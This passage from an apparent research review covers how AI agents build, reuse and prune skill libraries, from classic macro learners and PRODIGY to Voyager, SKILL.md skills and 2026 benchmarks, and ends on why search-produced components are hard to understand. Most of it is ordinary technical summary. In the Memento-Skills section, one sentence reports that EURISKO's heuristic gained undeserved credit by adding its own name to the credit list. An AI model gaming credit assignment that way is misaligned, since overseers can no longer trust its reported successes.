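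Xin and colleagues suggest penalising tactics that need too many arguments or apply too narrowly, though they did not test this. LILO, a 2023 system, writes documentation for the functions it learns. Librarian's use of a language model favours familiar-looking code, which may be easier to read but does not ensure that a reader will understand it correctly.

A system can also measure a library's usefulness directly by giving it to someone who has new work to do. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues did this with AI agents in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026). One agent wrote a library from a list of required features, and three other agents then used it to write programs. Each library's score depended on how many tests the programs passed and how simple the programs were compared with an expert's solutions. The benchmark has 15 libraries to design and 242 programs to write.

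Agents scored highest, 48.9, with libraries written by Claude Opus 5.5, slightly above the 46.6 they scored with established libraries written by people. With no library, they scored about 34. They passed roughly the same share of tests in every case, so nearly all of the difference came from simpler code. Agents using libraries written by DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 31.2, which was worse than having no library.

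The agents often rewrote features that the library already had. When Orlanski and colleagues examined a sample of programs with unnecessary code, they attributed 64 percent of cases to functions that were too rigid or too hard to use, and 14 percent to missing features. In another experiment, they told the agent designing the library to sketch some programs that would use it before writing it, to include working examples, and to have other agents try it out. These changes raised the score by 2.3 points.

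## How do language-model agents build and reuse skills?

Language-model agents can store a procedure in ordinary English or code, without special notation for states and operators, because the underlying model can read and write both. They usually store the procedure as a skill. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a skill format that agents from other companies can also use. Anthropic compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee.

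### What a skill contains

A skill in this format is a folder. It must contain a file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a short description and then instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and other files. As *VCE-Skill* (2026) explains, the agent at first sees only the name and description of each skill. If a description fits the task, the agent loads the instructions, and it opens the other files only as needed. An agent can therefore have hundreds of skills available while most of their text stays out of the *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. But a poor description may lead the agent to load the wrong skill or overlook the right one.

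*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents' skills, defines a skill more generally, as having four parts. An *applicability condition* determines whether the skill suits the current situation and goal. A *policy* selects the next action or calls another skill. A *termination condition* determines when to stop, and an *interface* gives the skill's name, inputs and outputs. The applicability condition is similar to a precondition in STRIPS, but STRIPS tried to prove that a precondition held, while an agent usually has to judge whether a skill applies from a sentence or two of English.

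Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, looked at what skill files contain in practice. They collected 18,463 skills from a public registry, skills.sh, and 23,199 from software projects on GitHub. Among those about software engineering, the median SKILL.md had 1,678 tokens (words or parts of words) in the registry and 1,114 in the projects. Only 14 percent of the registry skills and 8 percent of the project skills had a folder of scripts, so most were mainly text. Gao and colleagues then read 180 of the files, ten from each of 18 areas of software engineering, and classified their contents:

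| Content | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Purpose and when to use the skill | 100% |
| Recommended practices | 77% |
| How to use particular tools or scripts | 76% |
| Pointers to further documents | 72% |
| Order of steps | 68% |
| When and how to involve the user | 63% |
| Common failures and how to recover | 50% |
| Forbidden actions | 45% |
| How to check the finished work | 33% |

These percentages come from a sample spread evenly across the 18 areas, so they may not hold for skills in general. The last row matters because a model that does not check its work unprompted will probably not check it when using most of these skills.

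### Voyager's library of game programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first language-model agents with a growing skill library. The agent, also called Voyager, plays Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world, gather materials and make tools.

Voyager's skills are programs written by the language model GPT-4. For example, to make a stone shovel, GPT-4 writes a program and Voyager runs it in the game. If a message from the game shows that making sticks requires two more planks, GPT-4 adds code to get them. It also corrects the program in response to error messages. A second copy of GPT-4 then judges whether the program has succeeded, based on the task and the agent's current state, including what it is carrying, and suggests a correction if it hasn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

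Once the checker approves a program, Voyager stores it with a short description. It converts the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, Voyager finds the five skills whose embeddings match it best and gives them to GPT-4, which can call them in the new program. New skills can therefore build on older ones, and the library develops layers, as MACLEARN's did.

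STRIPS and OOPS needed people to put their tasks in a useful order. In Voyager, GPT-4 proposes the tasks, based on what the agent has and what it has already done. When Wang and colleagues replaced these proposals with random tasks, Voyager discovered 93 percent fewer kinds of item.

The full Voyager system found 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. To test the library, the researchers put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it three attempts at each of four new tasks, such as making a compass. With its library, Voyager succeeded every time and averaged 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the task. Without the library, it averaged 26 to 36 rounds and failed once. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with it and none without. Both agents used GPT-4, so we can't tell from this result whether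 the skills would work with another model.

Without the second copy of GPT-4 to check its work, Voyager found 73 percent fewer kinds of item. The checker still made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence that Voyager had beaten a spider. Such a mistake keeps a working program out of the library. If the checker instead judged a failed attempt successful, it would let in a faulty program that later skills could call.

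### Designs since Voyager

Later agents work with office documents, websites and software projects, where success is often harder to recognise than in Minecraft. Their skills contain more text, they often revise skills after storing them, and people share skills widely. Jiang and colleagues sort the designs into seven patterns:

- **Descriptions first:** the agent sees short descriptions and loads the full skill only when it needs it.
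- **Code as skill:** the agent stores and runs programs.
- **Enforced workflow:** the agent has to follow steps in a fixed order, such as writing tests before code.
- **Self-evolving library:** the agent adds and improves skills from its own experience.
- **Text with code:** written instructions cover the parts that need judgement, and code handles the routine steps.
- **Meta-skills:** some skills create or change other skills.
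- **Marketplace:** people publish skills for others to install.

Most systems combine two or more patterns. Voyager stores skills as code in a self-evolving library. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines four patterns, which are presenting descriptions first, enforcing workflows, mixing text with code, and distributing skills through a marketplace. Like Ren and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues also include skills trained into a model's weights, which people can't read the way they can read a SKILL.md file.

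### From a record to a skill

Suppose an agent has to add totals to a spreadsheet. It enters formulas, but the program that later reads the file does not calculate them, so the totals are blank. The agent now has a record of its reasoning, its actions and their results.

In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a simple method to turn records like this into skills. A language model reads each record separately and notes what led to success or failure. It then merges the notes in small groups, removing duplicates and making specific points more general, until a single set remains, which it writes up as a skill. From the spreadsheet record, it might produce an instruction to calculate the totals first and enter them as plain numbers. One of the more effective spreadsheet skills in the study contained similar advice, while a less effective one contained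 vague advice such as "resolve the contract before coding".

Skills made entirely from records of failed attempts performed worst. But some failures were useful, especially in simulated household tasks, where they showed which actions were impossible.

Judging a skill from its text is surprisingly hard. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which was better. It chose correctly in 46.4 percent of 151 pairs, no better than chance. When the skills' effects on task scores differed by at least five percentage points, it chose correctly only 15.8 percent of the time. An agent therefore needs to try a skill to find out whether it works.

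### How Memento-Skills revises its library

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, built a system that tests and rewrites its skills as it works, without changing its language model. It starts with five basic skills, including web search and terminal commands, and handles each training question as follows:

1. A *router* selects the skill that best fits the question. If none fits, the system can write a new one.
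2. The agent follows the skill and produces an answer.
3. A language model acting as judge compares this with the correct answer.
4. The system updates the skill's success rate. If the answer was correct, it moves on to the next question.
5. If the answer was wrong, a language model reads the record and the judge's explanation and picks the skill most responsible for the error.
6. The system rewrites that skill. If the skill has had enough uses and its success rate is too low, the system takes a fundamentally different approach or writes a new skill.
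7. The system makes up a test task and tries the changed skill on it. If the skill fails, the system restores the old version.
8. The agent tries the original question again, up to three times.

Identifying which skill caused a failure is a form of credit assignment. EURISKO assigned credit using a list of names, and one heuristic gained undeserved credit by adding its own name to the list. Memento-Skills uses a model to identify the skill from the record, and the model may pick the wrong one.

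The router needs to tell apart skills that use similar words but suit different tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained it on about 3,000 public skills. For each skill, a language model wrote requests it should handle and similar requests it should not. On 140 test requests, the router ranked the right skill first 60 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for an ordinary embedding model and 32 percent for keyword search. On complete tasks, the agent succeeded 80 percent of the time with the router, 79 percent with the embedding model and 50 percent with keyword search, so the extra training improved the ranking but barely changed the agent's success rate.

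Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system on two benchmarks. GAIA has practical questions that call for web browsing and other tools, and Humanity's Last Exam has difficult questions in eight academic subjects. For comparison, they tested a version that could not add or rewrite skills.

| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Training / test questions | 100 / 65 | 788 / 342 |
| Skills before / after training | 5 / 41 | 5 / 235 |
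| Training score, first / final round | 65.1% / 91.6% | 30.8% / 54.5% |
| Test score, no new or rewritten skills | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test score, full system | 66.0% | 38.7% |

The training scores come from repeated attempts at the same questions, with a judge that had the correct answers, so the test scores are better evidence. The gain on GAIA is about nine questions. Its cause is unclear, because the system never used most of its improved skills on the test, where the questions had too little in common with those in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the system often reused a skill from one biology question on another, and its test score more than doubled. In ordinary work there would be no answer key, so the system would need another way to tell whether it had succeeded.

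### Keeping a stored skill up to date

A skill may also become wrong when something outside it changes. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) gives the example of a skill that still refers to changelog.md after the project has renamed the file. Across 80 tasks, four agents took the required action 23 percentage points more often, on average, with a newer version of a skill than with the old one.

Updating a skill can cause errors too. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) examines three kinds: the agent edits the wrong part, leaves related instructions inconsistent, or follows a new restriction without completing the task. A method that identified the kind of change and then checked related instructions increased the rate of acceptable first attempts by 29.7 percentage points for one model and 9.4 for another.

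Software projects often don't update the skills they copy. Gao and colleagues traced 2,462 skills in software projects to originals in the registry. The projects never changed 53 percent of these copies after adopting them. For 40 percent of the unchanged copies, someone had since updated the original.

### Skills compared with macros and functions

A macro in MACLEARN always expands into the same jumps, and a function in DreamCoder always returns the same result for the same inputs. A code skill is similar, but its effects also depend on the websites, files and other programs it uses. Jiang and colleagues note that code skills are predictable and easy to test but tend to break when those things change.

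The meaning of a skill written in ordinary language depends on the model that reads it. If the skill says to check a spreadsheet, for example, one model might reopen the file and look at the cells, while another might only confirm that the program ran without an error. Both have followed the instruction, but only the first would notice a wrong total.

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) tested eleven models and found that text skills transferred to new tasks better than code skills. Skills for parts of a task could improve results, but skills for whole tasks made them worse. Similarly, a long macro saves more steps when it fits a problem, but it fits fewer problems.

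### Moving a skill to another model

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave the same published skills to a strong model, GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, first without the skills and then with them:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | gpt-5.4-mini | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 59.0 → 67.5 | 48.0 → 39.5 | 15.5 → 25.5 |
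| Finding figures in long Treasury documents | 52.9 → 57.1 | 21.4 → 14.3 | 17.1 → 8.6 |
| Analysing data | 82.0 → 86.0 | 77.3 → 81.3 | 74.7 → 68.7 |

The skills helped GPT-5.4 on every kind of task but lowered the smaller models' scores in four of six cases. They also lowered the scores of two small Qwen models.

To find out why, Lan and colleagues used a language model to turn each run into a list of labelled steps, then compared the lists. GPT-5.4 often inspected the file beforehand and checked the result afterwards, even though the skill did not mention these steps. The smaller models tended to skip them. Lan and colleagues then had a language model add the missing steps to the skills. With the revised skills, the smaller models scored higher than with the original skills or none. GPT-5.4's spreadsheet score also rose, from 67.5 percent to as much as 81.3 percent, probably because it had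 sometimes skipped the same steps.

The figures for the smaller models also suggest how a model update could change a skill's effect. If a company replaced gpt-4.1-mini with the newer gpt-5.4-mini, the spreadsheet skill would go from adding 10 points to subtracting 8.5, and the data-analysis skills would go from subtracting 6 points to adding 4. The agent's overall scores would still rise on both kinds of task because the newer model is better, so someone who looked only at those scores would not notice that the spreadsheet skill had become harmful.

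Skills have transferred better in some other experiments. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) reports that a library made with GPT-4o helped all six models that used it, and helped the smaller ones most. One of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 98.5 percent of a set of simulated household tasks with the library, slightly more than GPT-4o's 96.3 percent. In *SkillGen* (2026), 42 percent of 120 transfers between models raised the score by more than five percentage points, while 30 percent lowered it. On household tasks, the skills most useful to other models came from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, rather than from one of the strongest models.

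Even when a borrowed skill helps, a version revised for the model that will use it may work better. *SkillRevise* (2026) tested this on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved with its own skills. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 16 of them with no skills, 33 with GPT-5.5's skills and 41 with skills revised for Opus. Kimi 2.6 solved 16, 19 and 33. Two other models showed the same pattern. This choice of tasks favoured GPT-5.5's skills, which makes the revised skills' advantage more convincing.

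Anthropic advises developers to test a skill with every model they plan to use. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) proposes rerunning the same tests whenever the skill, the model or a connected tool changes. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* suggests that a skill may eventually need only to describe the desired result, leaving the model to work out how to achieve it. The text would then contain even less of the procedure and the skill's behaviour would depend more on the model, so the need for such tests may grow.

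## Does a growing library keep helping?

The first good macro in a library can greatly reduce the search, but every later one adds another option to try at each step. In the first section's puzzle, with 3 operators and a 12-step solution, one macro that fitted three times cut the solution to three steps and the number of sequences from 531,441 to 64. Suppose the program keeps storing macros that don't help with this puzzle, until it has 81 operators and macros in all. The solution is still three steps long, but there are 81^3 = 531,441 sequences of three steps, as many as there were without macros.

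The program also has to test whether each operator fits the current state. If every operator fits everywhere, a full search to the depth of the solution takes 797,160 tests with the three primitives and 538,083 with the 81 choices. But a macro usually has a larger pattern than a primitive, so it takes longer to test. If testing a macro takes more than 1.5 times as long as testing a primitive, the program with 78 macros is slower than the program with none, even though one of its macros solves the puzzle in three steps. This is an example of the *utility problem*, in which stored knowledge can take more time to search and apply than it saves.

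### Minton's measure

Steven Minton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied this problem with his 1985 planner MORRIS, which stored a piece of a plan only if it came up often or helped with a difficult subproblem. In a robot world with 26 operators, Minton compared MORRIS with a less selective learner called MAX and with a solver that did not learn. MORRIS performed better than MAX.

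Minton then turned to PRODIGY, a planner similar to STRIPS, and gave it a way to learn rules for choosing among its operators. He judged each rule by its utility:

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of matching

A rule saves time only when the program uses it, but matching takes time whenever the program tests the rule. Mitchell's robot took about 14 milliseconds to test a rule. A rule that replaced a 5.5-second decision with a 0.2-second one would be worth keeping if the robot used it about once in every 380 tests. A rule that saved only a tenth of a second would have to apply about once in every seven tests.

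PRODIGY learned by *explanation-based learning*. It used its description of the domain to prove why a choice had succeeded or failed, then turned the proof into a general rule. It monitored each new rule on further problems and discarded any that took more time to match than they seemed to save. Only about 20 percent of the rules survived, according to a review of Minton's 1988 book on the system (Zito-Wolf, *Book Review*, 1991).

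With the surviving rules, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times as fast as before in all three test domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop). This was close to its speed with rules that people had written. The learned rules also beat macros in two of the three domains. Minton found that PRODIGY needed both to simplify each rule, so that it took less time to match, and then to discard the poor ones.

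Zito-Wolf raised several doubts. Rules that eliminate bad choices should save more as problems get harder, but the results did not clearly show this. Minton had also arranged the training problems from easy to hard, because PRODIGY learned its best rules from simple examples and tended to learn overly specific ones from complex examples. Finally, if the program credited part of a saving to a useless rule, it could underestimate the utility of the rule that produced the saving.

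### One expensive rule or many cheap ones

Soar, which makes a rule called a chunk whenever it resolves an impasse, had a different form of the problem. A single chunk could be so slow to match that Soar took longer with it than without it. Suppose a chunk's conditions describe a path through six connections, and each place on the map connects to four others. Soar may have to check 4^6 = 4,096 paths to find out whether the chunk applies. The chunk lets Soar skip a search through its operators, but Soar then does a similar search every time it matches the chunk.

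Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom called these rules *expensive chunks* and in 1990 proposed allowing an object only one value for each attribute. A place could no longer have four values for "connected to", though it could have one for "north of here" and another for "east of here". Each condition can then match in at most one way, so the time needed to match a chunk grows only in proportion to its number of conditions. But a chunk learned this way covers one particular route through the map, so Soar has to learn more of them.

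Even rules that are each quick to match could slow Soar down if it learned enough of them. Robert Doorenbos tested this in 1993 with several systems, one of which learned 113,938 rules. With the standard matching methods, the systems did slow down as they learned, partly because each change in memory affected more and more rules. Doorenbos then changed the matcher to skip work on rules that could not yet match, and two systems learned more than 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. Mitchell's robot, which tested its rules one by one, would have needed about 23 minutes per decision to test that many.

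So the time it takes to use a library does not have to grow in proportion to its size. It depends on how long each component takes to test and how many components the system can safely ignore. However, the Soar experiments mainly measured speed, and a system can match a useless rule very quickly.

### How a time limit can change the result

Experiments on the utility problem usually stopped a program if it took too long on a problem. Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991), in *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL*, showed how this could reverse the result. They made up solving times for five problems and added up the total time with and without learning, counting each unsolved problem as the full time limit:

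| Time limit per problem | Total without learning | Total with learning | Apparent effect of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.50 s | 2.98 s | 19% slower |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.00 s | 3.48 s | 16% slower |
| 3 seconds | 4.50 s | 3.61 s | 20% faster |
| Long enough to solve everything | 7.50 s | 3.61 s | 52% faster |

In this example, learning slows the program down on three of the easier problems but makes it much faster on the hardest one. With a short time limit, neither version solves the hardest problem, so the results don't show that benefit. Leaving out unsolved problems doesn't fix this, because it removes the cases where learning matters most. With a one-second limit, leaving them out makes the program look 62 percent slower with learning.

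The way a program looks up its stored knowledge can have a similar effect. With a two-second limit, the total time is 3.50 seconds without learning. With learning, it rises to 3.61 seconds if the program checks every stored item in turn, but falls to 2.82 seconds if the lookup time does not grow with the library. An experimenter might blame learning for a slowdown caused by poor indexing.

Counting search steps instead of seconds introduces the opposite bias. Each step takes longer once the program has more macros or rules to test, so a program can take fewer steps and still be slower. These examples make "learning made it slower" hard to interpret without knowing the time limit and the indexing method, but they don't show that the utility problem was imaginary.

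### Skills written before any experience

A language-model agent loads only the skills that seem relevant, so it does not test every stored skill at every step. A large library can still slow the agent down and raise its costs, and it can also make the agent fail, because a skill may contain bad advice. Recent experiments therefore mostly measure how many tasks an agent completes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested agents on 84 tasks in 11 fields, using fixed test scripts to check the results. Each agent worked once without skills and once with skills that people had selected and reviewed. Five of the seven agents also did the tasks after writing skills for themselves. The table shows the percentage of tasks those five completed:

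| Model | No skills | Its own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6 | 25.0 | 44.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6 | 32.0 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 27.7 |

Curated skills raised the score by an average of 16.2 percentage points across all seven agents, although they lowered it on 16 of the 84 tasks. The agents' own skills lowered the score by an average of 1.3 points. Without GPT-5.2, the average loss is only about 0.3 points, so the result is better evidence that these skills were useless than that they were harmful. Li and colleagues found that many of the agents' skills were too vague, for example recommending a software library without explaining which of its functions to use. On specialised tasks, the agents often failed to identify the need for expert knowledge.

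This experiment does not test a growing library. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agent writes its skills after seeing the task and uses them immediately. It has no prior experience with the task, no chance to correct a bad skill, and no later task where a good one could help.

Model-written skills can become much better when a system optimises them. *Skill∞* (2026) reports that automatically optimised skills scored 60.7 percent on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4 percent for human-curated skills and 45.5 percent for no skills. Skills that the agent wrote for itself without further optimisation scored 42.9 percent, slightly worse than no skills.

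### Growth over a series of similar tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFLOW*, tested libraries that grow. Their benchmark has 166 office tasks in 20 families, such as replenishing stock or reconciling documents. The eight or nine tasks in each family follow the same general procedure and get harder. An agent starts each family with no skills. After each task, the agent receives a record of its work and a list of what was wrong or missing, and can then add, rewrite or delete skills.

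The table lists the 11 models by the number of skills they produced per family. "Use" is the share of tasks in which the agent opened at least one stored skill, and the last column is the change in the percentage of tasks completed:

| Model | Skills per family | Use | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.05 | 46% | +8.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 1.05 | 81% | +3.6 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 1.1 | 85% | −6.0 |
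| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.5 | 61% | +2.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 | 67% | +0.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.5 | 33% | +6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.55 | 73% | +6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.55 | 53% | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.6 | 51% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 5.2 | 67% | −0.6 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 5.45 | 12% | −0.6 |

The average change is a gain of 1.8 points, where one task out of 166 is worth 0.6 points. Zhao and colleagues argue that a few skills, revised repeatedly, work better than many narrow ones. The three models with the most skills gained nothing from them, and their agents tended to add a new skill after almost every task. These larger libraries were mostly a waste of effort. With one of them, MiniMax M2.7 wrote almost twice as much text per task as it did without skills, and its cost per task rose by 42 percent.

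A small library did not guarantee success either. GPT 5.3 Codex kept about one skill per family and used its skills more often than any other model, yet it completed ten fewer tasks with them than without them. Frequent use makes a good skill more valuable, as in Minton's formula, but it also makes a bad one more harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that once a model had stored a mistaken procedure, it often repeated the mistake in later tasks. Almost every model could write skills, but the more important difference between models was whether they could recognise and repair bad ones.

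Claude Opus 4.6 did this best, completing 118 tasks instead of 104. When the researchers gave it the full history of its previous work instead of skills, it completed 51 percent of the tasks, compared with 63 percent when it had neither. Its improvement with skills therefore did not come simply from having more information about earlier tasks.

### Checking, choosing and removing skills

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, recorded what happened to one library as it grew. Their system, SELM, manages skills for an agent whose language model stays the same. Here the agent used a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to edit spreadsheets:

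| Stage | Active skills | Changes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | – | 17.5% |
| After round 1 | 10 | 5 added, 3 marked down | 17.5% |
| After round 2 | 11 | 2 added, 4 marked down | 30.0% |
| After a final review | 11 | 2 added, 2 edited, 2 marked down | 36.4%, on new tasks |

Doubling the number of skills did not change the score, while the second round raised it by 12.5 points with only one more active skill. Hu and colleagues conclude that growth alone does not help. Their example fits that conclusion, but it comes from one run. The second round also both added skills and marked others down, and the table does not separate the effects of the two changes. The last score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because it comes from different tasks, of which the agent solved 30.0 percent without skills.

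A second experiment, with Claude Opus 4.6, is clearer because Hu and colleagues switched off parts of SELM separately. The full system solved 56.5 percent of the spreadsheet tasks, compared with 44.3 percent for the same model without skills.

| Part switched off | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Testing a changed library before accepting it | 42.5% |
| Considering past usefulness when choosing skills | 49.2% |
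| Keeping a list of removed skills so that they cannot return | 50.4% |

Testing each changed library before accepting it mattered most. SELM tries the library on a separate set of tasks and keeps it only if the score improves. Without that test, the agent did slightly worse than with no skills. PRODIGY's monitoring had a similar purpose, and Voyager also did much worse without a checker. All three needed a reasonably reliable way to tell whether a change or an attempt had succeeded.

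SELM chooses three skills for each task, weighting past usefulness at 60 percent and relevance at 40 percent. Its measure of usefulness is cruder than Minton's. It is a running average of the agent's scores on tasks for which SELM chose the skill, with no estimate of what the agent would have scored without it. A skill that SELM tends to choose for easy tasks will therefore look useful even if it contributes nothing. Including this measure still worked better than choosing by relevance alone.

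Choosing the right skills gets harder when an agent has to search a large public collection. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) repeated SkillsBench under increasingly realistic conditions. Performance dropped substantially when the agent had to decide which curated skills to load, and again when the researchers mixed in unrelated ones. In other conditions, the agent had to find its own skills in a collection of 34,000. One model, Kimi, loaded skills much more readily than the others but did no better as a result.

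Rewriting the retrieved skills to suit the task recovered much of the lost performance, provided the originals were reasonably relevant and well written. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* reports that retrieval and rewriting raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7 to 65.5 percent. A large collection can therefore be useful, but the agent has to do extra work on each task to benefit.

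### Repeated text and skill debt

Libraries also grow because systems store the same advice many times. *SkillZip Pro* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined three libraries built from the records of systems that revise their own skills. Each had 17 files and about 20,000 tokens, and between 79 and 84 percent of the text was repeated. One set of rules for writing mathematical answers appeared in 16 places. These figures probably overstate the usual repetition, because the researchers saved every round of revision as a separate file.

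Bai and colleagues also tested smaller libraries, built in a similar way, on 102 new tasks. The agent solved 43 percent of them without skills, 47 percent with the machine-revised library and 49 percent with a short skill written by a person. These success rates are too close to show which option was best. The machine-revised library was about eight times as long as the human-written skill, but the extra text brought no clear benefit.

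Their tool, SkillZip Pro, is designed to remove repeated text while keeping every instruction available. It shortened two of the three large libraries by an average of 35 percent and left the third unchanged because the compressed version failed the tool's own checks. It also removed 38 percent of the text from a skill that a company used to moderate content, without reducing accuracy. A more aggressive setting removed 71 percent, and accuracy fell by as much as 26 points, evidently because some of the text that looked redundant was needed.

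Where the shared text is stored also affects how much the agent must read. A simpler method moved all repeated passages into one file that the agent reached from the main instructions. This reduced storage, but the agent had to read the whole file on every task, including passages meant for other kinds of work. This is another form of the utility problem, in which the agent processes extra tokens instead of spending extra time on matching.

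Programmers use the term *technical debt* for shortcuts that save work now but make later changes harder. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (Zhao, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar *skill debt*, which builds up when an agent keeps unverified, overlapping or outdated skills that influence its later work. The people in charge may not know which skills the agent used, whether they helped, or whether a skill suits only the situation it came from. The essay explains the concept but does not measure it.

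In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) try to reduce what they call skill technical debt, which includes duplicates, missing checks, outdated code and skills whose outputs no longer fit the inputs of others. Such a fault may do no harm while the agent uses the skill alone, but it causes trouble later when the agent retrieves the wrong copy or combines the skill with another. If the agent only works around the fault during a task, the faulty skill stays in the library.

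Their tool merges duplicates, repairs or removes failing skills, and adds missing checks, using simple rules and almost no calls to a language model. On simulated household tasks, it improved agents that relied heavily on retrieval by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points. The researchers had only 229 real skills, so they filled their larger test libraries of up to 2,000 skills with deliberately damaged copies. Tests on those libraries can measure how well the tool handles known faults, but not how quickly such faults build up in practice.

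### What carries over from the older experiments

The older and newer systems face the same trade-off. A component helps when it saves more work over all its uses than keeping it available adds. Selective storage helped in both periods. PRODIGY kept about a fifth of its rules, and DreamProver did better with a few general lemmas than with many narrow ones. SELM removed only 3 of its 14 skills in the spreadsheet run, but it tested each batch of changes before accepting it.

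A bad macro or PRODIGY rule mainly wasted time, whereas a bad skill can make an agent give the wrong answer. Deleting the least used components is a sensible way to save time, but it may leave a harmful skill that is often used in place, as the results for GPT 5.3 Codex suggest. It could also remove a rarely used skill that prevents a serious mistake.

The Soar results do not show that an agent could manage 100,000 skills. Soar's matcher finds exactly the rules that apply, whereas an agent has to guess from descriptions which skills are relevant, and a larger library gives it more chances to guess wrong. The search through 34,000 public skills is a closer comparison, but those skills came from many sources rather than from one agent's learning.

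SkillsBench counts a task as failed if the agent runs out of time, so a skill that gives good advice but slows the agent down could appear to make it less capable. With a longer limit, the same skill might appear to help.

The newer experiments also cover fairly little growth. SkillsBench has none, SkillFlow starts again after eight or nine tasks, and SELM allows at most 30 active skills. Memento-Skills built a larger library of 235 skills but compared test scores only for the starting skills and the finished library, so the result does not show whether the last hundred skills helped.

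## Why do learned components become hard to understand?

A library can improve an agent's results even if nobody knows what most of it does. One explanation distinguishes two ways of making things. In *design*, people build parts and work out simple, accurate accounts of them at the same time. In *search*, a process tries many candidates and keeps whichever scores best, without producing such an account. The first section's definition of opacity comes from this argument.

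### Design and search

Designers alternate between construction, joining materials into something that works, and *factorization*, dividing the result into parts that people can use without remembering the details. For example, a programmer might write one long script that sets up a project on a remote server. The loop that waits for the server is fiddly, so the programmer moves it into its own function and adds a one-line description. After that, people can usually use the function by reading only the description.

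A description must be simple, and accurate enough that someone who relies on it should not be harmed or surprised. An artifact is fully comprehensible if people have such descriptions of the whole, its parts, and the parts of those parts, with only a little extra machinery joining them at each level. A car meets this standard, but a neural network that distinguishes cats from dogs does not. The network has a simple description as a whole (it takes a picture and returns a label), but its insides aren't divided into parts that have their own descriptions.

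Trial-and-error search does not divide a solution into separate parts, because it can succeed without doing so. Very few possible valid Python programs are tidy enough to pass a code review, so a search that selects only for results will usually find a tangled one. Explaining a tangled program afterwards is harder than designing one that can be explained, because a designer can reject any version that is hard to explain.

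Evolution is a search that has produced systems people only partly understand. A person can roughly work out the purposes of an animal's organs, but understanding drops off quickly at finer levels, and much of medicine still depends on trying things to see what helps. Dividing a system into parts makes it easier to explain but does not by itself explain it. People have also long relied on search. They bred crops for thousands of years without knowing genetics, and they developed the smallpox vaccine before they had a clear concept of a virus.

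A search can also score candidates on how easy they are to understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that many models usually fit a limited dataset with nearly the same accuracy, and that some of them are probably simple enough to read, such as a short list of if-then rules. If Rudin is right, search produces opaque results mainly because people rarely include understandability in the score.

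### Search that produces parts

Library learning is a good test of the argument because systems such as DreamCoder and Stitch do factorize when they move shared code into functions. Some of these functions, such as those in DreamCoder's sorting program, are ones a designer might have written, and DreamCoder's developers describe the knowledge it learns as interpretable.

These systems choose components that reduce the number of symbols needed to write a program, and such components may have no recognisable purpose. Leroy's function that copies two values and prints their sum is an example. A person may therefore still have to work out how to explain the components that a program finds.

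### Six layers of three calls

Suppose every component in a library calls three components from the layer below. A first-layer component then unfolds into three primitive steps, and a second-layer component into nine. A sixth-layer component unfolds into 3^6 = 729 steps, although its own definition contains only three calls.

If each of the five lower layers has three components, a person can check the whole structure by reading 16 short definitions. With twelve layers, the number of primitive steps rises to 531,441, but there are still only 34 definitions to read. At each level, the reader compares one definition with the descriptions of the three components it calls, and can ignore everything further down. Similarly, programmers who use a database think about rows and tables and ignore the contents of the computer's memory.

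Depth alone therefore need not make a component hard to understand, as long as every layer has a reliable explanation. Suppose each explanation has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 16 are right is then 85 percent, and the chance that all 34 are right is 71 percent. If the components in the six-layer example shared nothing, the top one would depend on 364 definitions, and the chance that all their explanations were right would be less than 3 percent.

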